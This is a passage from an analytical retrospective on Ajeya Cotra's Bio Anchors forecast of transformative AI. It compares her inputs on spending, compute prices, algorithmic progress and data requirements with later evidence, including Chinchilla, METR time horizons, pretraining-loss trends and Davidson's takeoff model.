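| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4-fold growth a year | About $400 million in early 2025, after 2.6-fold growth a year |
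| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025, growing 1.3-fold a year | Several times higher, growing about 1.35-fold a year |
| Length of training runs | No separate input | Adds about 1.3-fold a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold a year | About 3-fold a year, very uncertain |
| Effective compute | 7-fold a year to 2025, then 2.5-fold | 11-fold to 14-fold a year |

### Spending, prices and longer runs

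By outside estimates, GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, GPT-4 about $50 million in 2022, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, about $400 million. Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 was therefore somewhat high, unless a company spent more on a model it never released.

Cotra was too pessimistic about the price of computation. Training GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which at a cost of $50 million comes to 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Her forecast implied less than a third of that for 2022. In 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. According to Hadshar, she did so because a newer chip was two to three times as powerful, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and training made better use of the chips.

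The errors in spending and price nearly cancel. A $1 billion run at her original price would have used 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and the largest real runs passed 10^26 FLOP that year. This is a good result for a five-year forecast of training compute, which grew about a thousandfold over that period.

The length of training runs needs to be counted separately only under some measures of spending. Cotra used the hourly price of renting a chip, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, and the extra computation is counted under spending. Alexander counts what companies spend on chips and data centres. A company that owns its chips can do twice as much computation by running them for twice as long, without buying more, so longer runs have to be counted separately. Epoch AI's trends for spending and hardware multiply to about 3.5-fold a year, and longer runs would account for most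 of the difference between that and 4.5-fold.

Cotra's spending forecast may be further off in the coming years. She expected spending to grow much more slowly after 2025 and to reach her ceiling, 1% of US GDP, in about 2042. If spending kept growing 2.6-fold a year from $400 million, it would reach that ceiling in about 2032.

### Algorithms

Cotra relied on a study of image classifiers that implied algorithms became 1.7 times as efficient each year, but she lowered the rate to about 1.3 times. The only other systematic study she knew of covered six fields, mostly before the boom in neural networks. Paul Christiano read it as showing that the required computation halved every 13 to 36 months, which also seemed to support a slower rate.

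Later research instead found faster progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which found that the computation needed for a given result in image classification had halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Alexander attributes the gap to the difficulty of the task, which can change measured progress tenfold. Researchers had already found most of the simple savings for the easy task of matching an old classifier, but they had more room to improve at the frontier.

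The 3-fold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also says that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold.

It is also unclear how much of this progress comes from algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so they combine to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Better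 recipes alone account for only 1.24-fold a year, slightly less than Cotra assumed.

This doesn't make her forecast more accurate, since companies benefit from better data as much as from better algorithms. The experiment also used only about a ten-millionth of the computation used in the largest training runs. Patel and Han think the main value of many new model designs was to make huge training runs possible, which an experiment on small models cannot measure. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. Bio Anchors depends on the rate of improvement for models far larger than those in either group, which nobody has measured.

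### What faster growth does to the date

In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra's median requirement was near 10^34, eleven orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, closing the gap takes 11 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The growth Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson | 3.6 | 20 | 2040 |
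| The same, with the image-classification rate left at 1.7 | 4.7 | 16 | 2036 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 3-fold | 8.3 | 12 | 2032 |
| Alexander's figure for actual growth | 10.7 | 11 | 2031 |

This simplification ignores every ceiling in the model. It gives 2040 for the slower rate, while Cotra's model gave 2052, because her spending slows after 2025 and all her trends eventually level off. The table is better evidence of the size of the error, roughly nine years, than of the date. Correcting the input for algorithms alone removes eight of those nine years.

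A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that Cotra had settled on the date in advance because of social pressure, and that she would have adjusted something else if she had used a faster rate for algorithms. Alexander replied that she had little evidence to choose from, and that the forecast would still have come out much too late if she had rounded the study's rate up instead of down. The table supports his point about the rate, but it can't show what she would have done with a different one.

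Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress and spending would start to matter at about the time the faster trend reaches 10^34. She allowed algorithms to become at most 100,000 times as efficient, and if their efficiency tripled every year, they would reach that limit around 2030. Spending would reach its limit at about the same time. Reaching the long-horizon anchor's 10^38 would require gains that her model rules out for decades.

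Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones, but the report card reached that date only with a second change. Updating the growth of computation and algorithms alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The report card's author also guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used this to cut the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. That change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, and with growth slowing as budgets ran into limits, his average was 2030.

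The earlier date therefore comes partly from the faster trends and partly from a guess about what AI could do in 2024. It also refers to AI that could do every task in the economy, which is a more demanding standard than Cotra's TAI.

On the faster trend, the largest run of 2026 uses the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, and TAI has not arrived. This counts against the lifetime anchor, but not conclusively, because Cotra thought algorithms would have much less room to improve if that anchor were right. If algorithms could improve only tenfold, the largest run would be equivalent to a few times 10^27 FLOP, which is below the median. The faster trend reaches the short-horizon anchor's 10^31 around the start of 2028.

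### Chinchilla and the need for data

Cotra first took a value of 1 from theory for the exponent α, which relates training data to the number of parameters, then lowered it to 0.8. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a comparison of many ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion, which makes α equal to 1.

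The team tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla took about as much computation to train as Gopher and performed better.

The change in α increases the amount of data Bio Anchors requires. Cotra's figure of 3 × 10^14 parameters is 3,000 times GPT-3's 10^11. Scaling up by that factor would increase the data about 600-fold with an α of 0.8 and 3,000-fold with an α of 1, so the change raises the training requirement fivefold.

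Chinchilla also showed that models like GPT-3 were trained on too little data for their size. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about two for GPT-3. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it would take about 10^31 FLOP. That equals the short-horizon anchor's median and is ten times the figure for the language-model anchor Cotra added in 2022.

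Chinchilla's discovery about training more efficiently raises the estimate because Bio Anchors takes the size of the model from the brain and then estimates how much data a model of that size needs. But Chinchilla also found that a smaller model trained on more data can do better for the same computation. If that holds at the scale of a transformative model, such a model might be much smaller than Cotra assumed, and the requirement could fall.

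Companies have since gone further in that direction. Patel and Han say that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data for their size as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because smaller models cost less to run. The rule minimises only the cost of training. They also describe frontier datasets as hundreds of trillions of tokens, so 6 × 10^15 tokens would be at least several times as much. It is an open question whether text written by AI can make up the difference, and a forecast based on computation leaves this out.

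### How the superforecasters' inputs fared

The slower inputs that moved Cotra's median to about 2090 came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The tournament involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question that Hadshar used.

The tournament's forecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4's training had probably already cost more than that when the tournament closed in October 2022, though OpenAI had not yet announced the model. Their forecasts of chip prices and spending imply that the largest run in 2024 would use about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4 had already used. They were also too pessimistic about chip prices, even though they made their forecasts two years after Cotra.

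Hadshar's account suggests why the forecasters did so badly on spending. Many estimated what a training run cost at the time and applied a modest multiplier, and some used outdated hardware prices. Cotra instead asked what a rich company could afford if it expected a huge return, and worked backwards.

They predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra, but still underestimated it. They expected the required computation to halve every 1.6 years, which is a 1.5-fold improvement a year and closer to 3-fold than her 1.3-fold. Their question concerned only image classification.

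The superforecasters doubted the model as well as its inputs. With their inputs, it gives about a 35% chance that training a transformative model will be affordable by 2070. Their median direct estimate of the chance of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, with TAI defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They gave AGI a 13% chance by the same year, so some of this difference could reflect doubt that AGI would speed up growth so much. But their answers weren't fully consistent, because they gave growth above 15% a lower chance by 2100 (3%) than by 2070.

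### Two kinds of horizon

METR's time horizon and Cotra's effective horizon length are both durations, and people often confuse them. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a trained model can do, while the effective horizon length measures how much experience a model needs during training to get one useful piece of feedback.

A model can have a very short effective horizon length and a long time horizon. Suppose a model learned everything from predicting the next word, with feedback about once per subjective second, and could then write software that would take a person a week. Its effective horizon length would be about a second and its time horizon would be a week. The short-horizon anchor represents this possibility.

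Cotra's short-horizon anchor is the hypothesis that a brain-sized model might become transformative by training on data points lasting seconds to minutes. In his retrospective, Alexander confuses the length of these data points with the length of the tasks a model can do. He writes that METR's results rule the anchor out, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and has not become AGI. But nobody has trained a brain-sized model, so the results can't rule it out. If anything, they support it, since models have learned to do long tasks after training that consisted largely of predicting text.

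In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR put the longest time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows roughly 10-fold a year, almost the same as effective compute. The match could be a coincidence, since companies have also trained models on long tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and have let them do more computation while answering.

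Nobody can work out an effective horizon length from METR's figures without knowing how much of that training used long tasks. Software is also a favourable case, because a program can often check the answer within seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A time horizon of 27 hours is good evidence that AI is becoming useful for AI research, but much weaker evidence about how much training AI would need to run a company or a laboratory, where feedback can take months.

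### The fall in pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by loss and use it in shared safety standards.

Two days later, Cotra and her colleagues at METR analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

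This measure is closer to Bio Anchors than a time horizon is, because scaling laws relate loss to computation. Under an ordinary scaling law, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in effective compute should make the loss fall ever more slowly. Unless the scaling law had changed, the loss could fall seven times as fast only if effective compute gained at least seven times as many orders of magnitude a year, which is hard to believe as a lasting trend.

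The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with much more computation available. If the recent fall is spread over those two years as well as the nine months since February, it comes to about 0.04 a year, twice the earlier rate. The data come from one company, so other companies' records would help show whether the acceleration is general.

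Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 scaling law gave Cotra her exponent of 0.8, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

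If the faster fall continues, Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress will have been even further off than the retrospective found. That would not show which anchor is right, because nobody knows what loss a transformative model would have, or whether lower loss is what models need to become transformative.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Bio Anchors treats algorithmic progress as a trend that depends only on the calendar. Davidson's 2023 model lets AI contribute to it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that he kept the method of Bio Anchors for estimating the training requirement and added the effect of automating research on software and chips. The model works as follows:

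1. It starts with the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. It assumes that AI able to do 20% of them needs much less. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times less.
3. As training runs grow between those levels, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in research, and algorithms and chips improve faster.
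4. Investors notice how much money AI could make and pay for larger runs, which automate more tasks.

In this model, an AI counts as able to do a task only if companies could profitably reorganise their work around it within a year.

A 10,000-fold increase would take ten years at the original settings' growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. Davidson expected it to take about three years with the feedback from automation and investment. The median date moved only from 2053 to 2043, partly because AI has to be good at research before it can speed research up, and under the original settings that was still more than a decade away.

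*Takeoff speeds report* also describes a trade-off between the length of a takeoff and the date of AGI. For a given training requirement, AGI arrives later if AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks very abruptly, because earlier systems do little to speed up research.

In February 2026 Alexander wrote that this feedback had barely begun. By November there was evidence that it was under way. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent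 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson changed his view of when AI research would be fully automated more than his view of what would happen afterwards. He wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster, so he now expected full automation sooner. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. A doubling in the speed of progress without more computation for experiments is evidence against economists who expected a shortage of computation to slow progress early, but the shortage could still slow it later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which would require more chips.

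### How Cotra changed her forecast

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for TAI from 2050 to 2040. Some of the change came from the inputs. The almost tenfold increase in FLOP per dollar by itself made the median roughly three or four years earlier, though she also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

A good part of the rest came from a change in what she was forecasting, since she now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough. For this easier target, she added a language-model anchor that needed only about 10^30 FLOP, compared with the old median of around 10^34. At the growth rates in her original model, closing that gap of four orders of magnitude would take more than ten years. She gave the new anchor only part of the weight, so its effect was smaller, but it could easily account for half of the revision.

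Cotra's two medians refer to different events, so the gap between them doesn't simply measure a change of mind. Someone who had always expected AI research to be automated in 2040, and the remaining jobs in 2050, could have published both dates without changing any belief. Cotra did change some beliefs, but she wrote that this was mostly because of reflection and discussion, and less because of events in the world. The commenter who suspected social pressure took this as support for his suspicion, because her estimate had moved in the same direction as opinion around her. He conceded that she revised it before the release of ChatGPT, which caused the largest shift in opinion.

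According to the same commenter, none of the main changes she listed was a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She got closer to current forecasts largely by lowering the requirement, and her rate of algorithmic progress, which Alexander blames for most of the error, changed little.

Cotra's recent forecasts concern events other than TAI. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population will probably exist by early 2036, which implies a median for TAI no later than that. In January 2026 she published predictions for AI's progress during the year. In February, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisited them ten months ahead of schedule, because her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.
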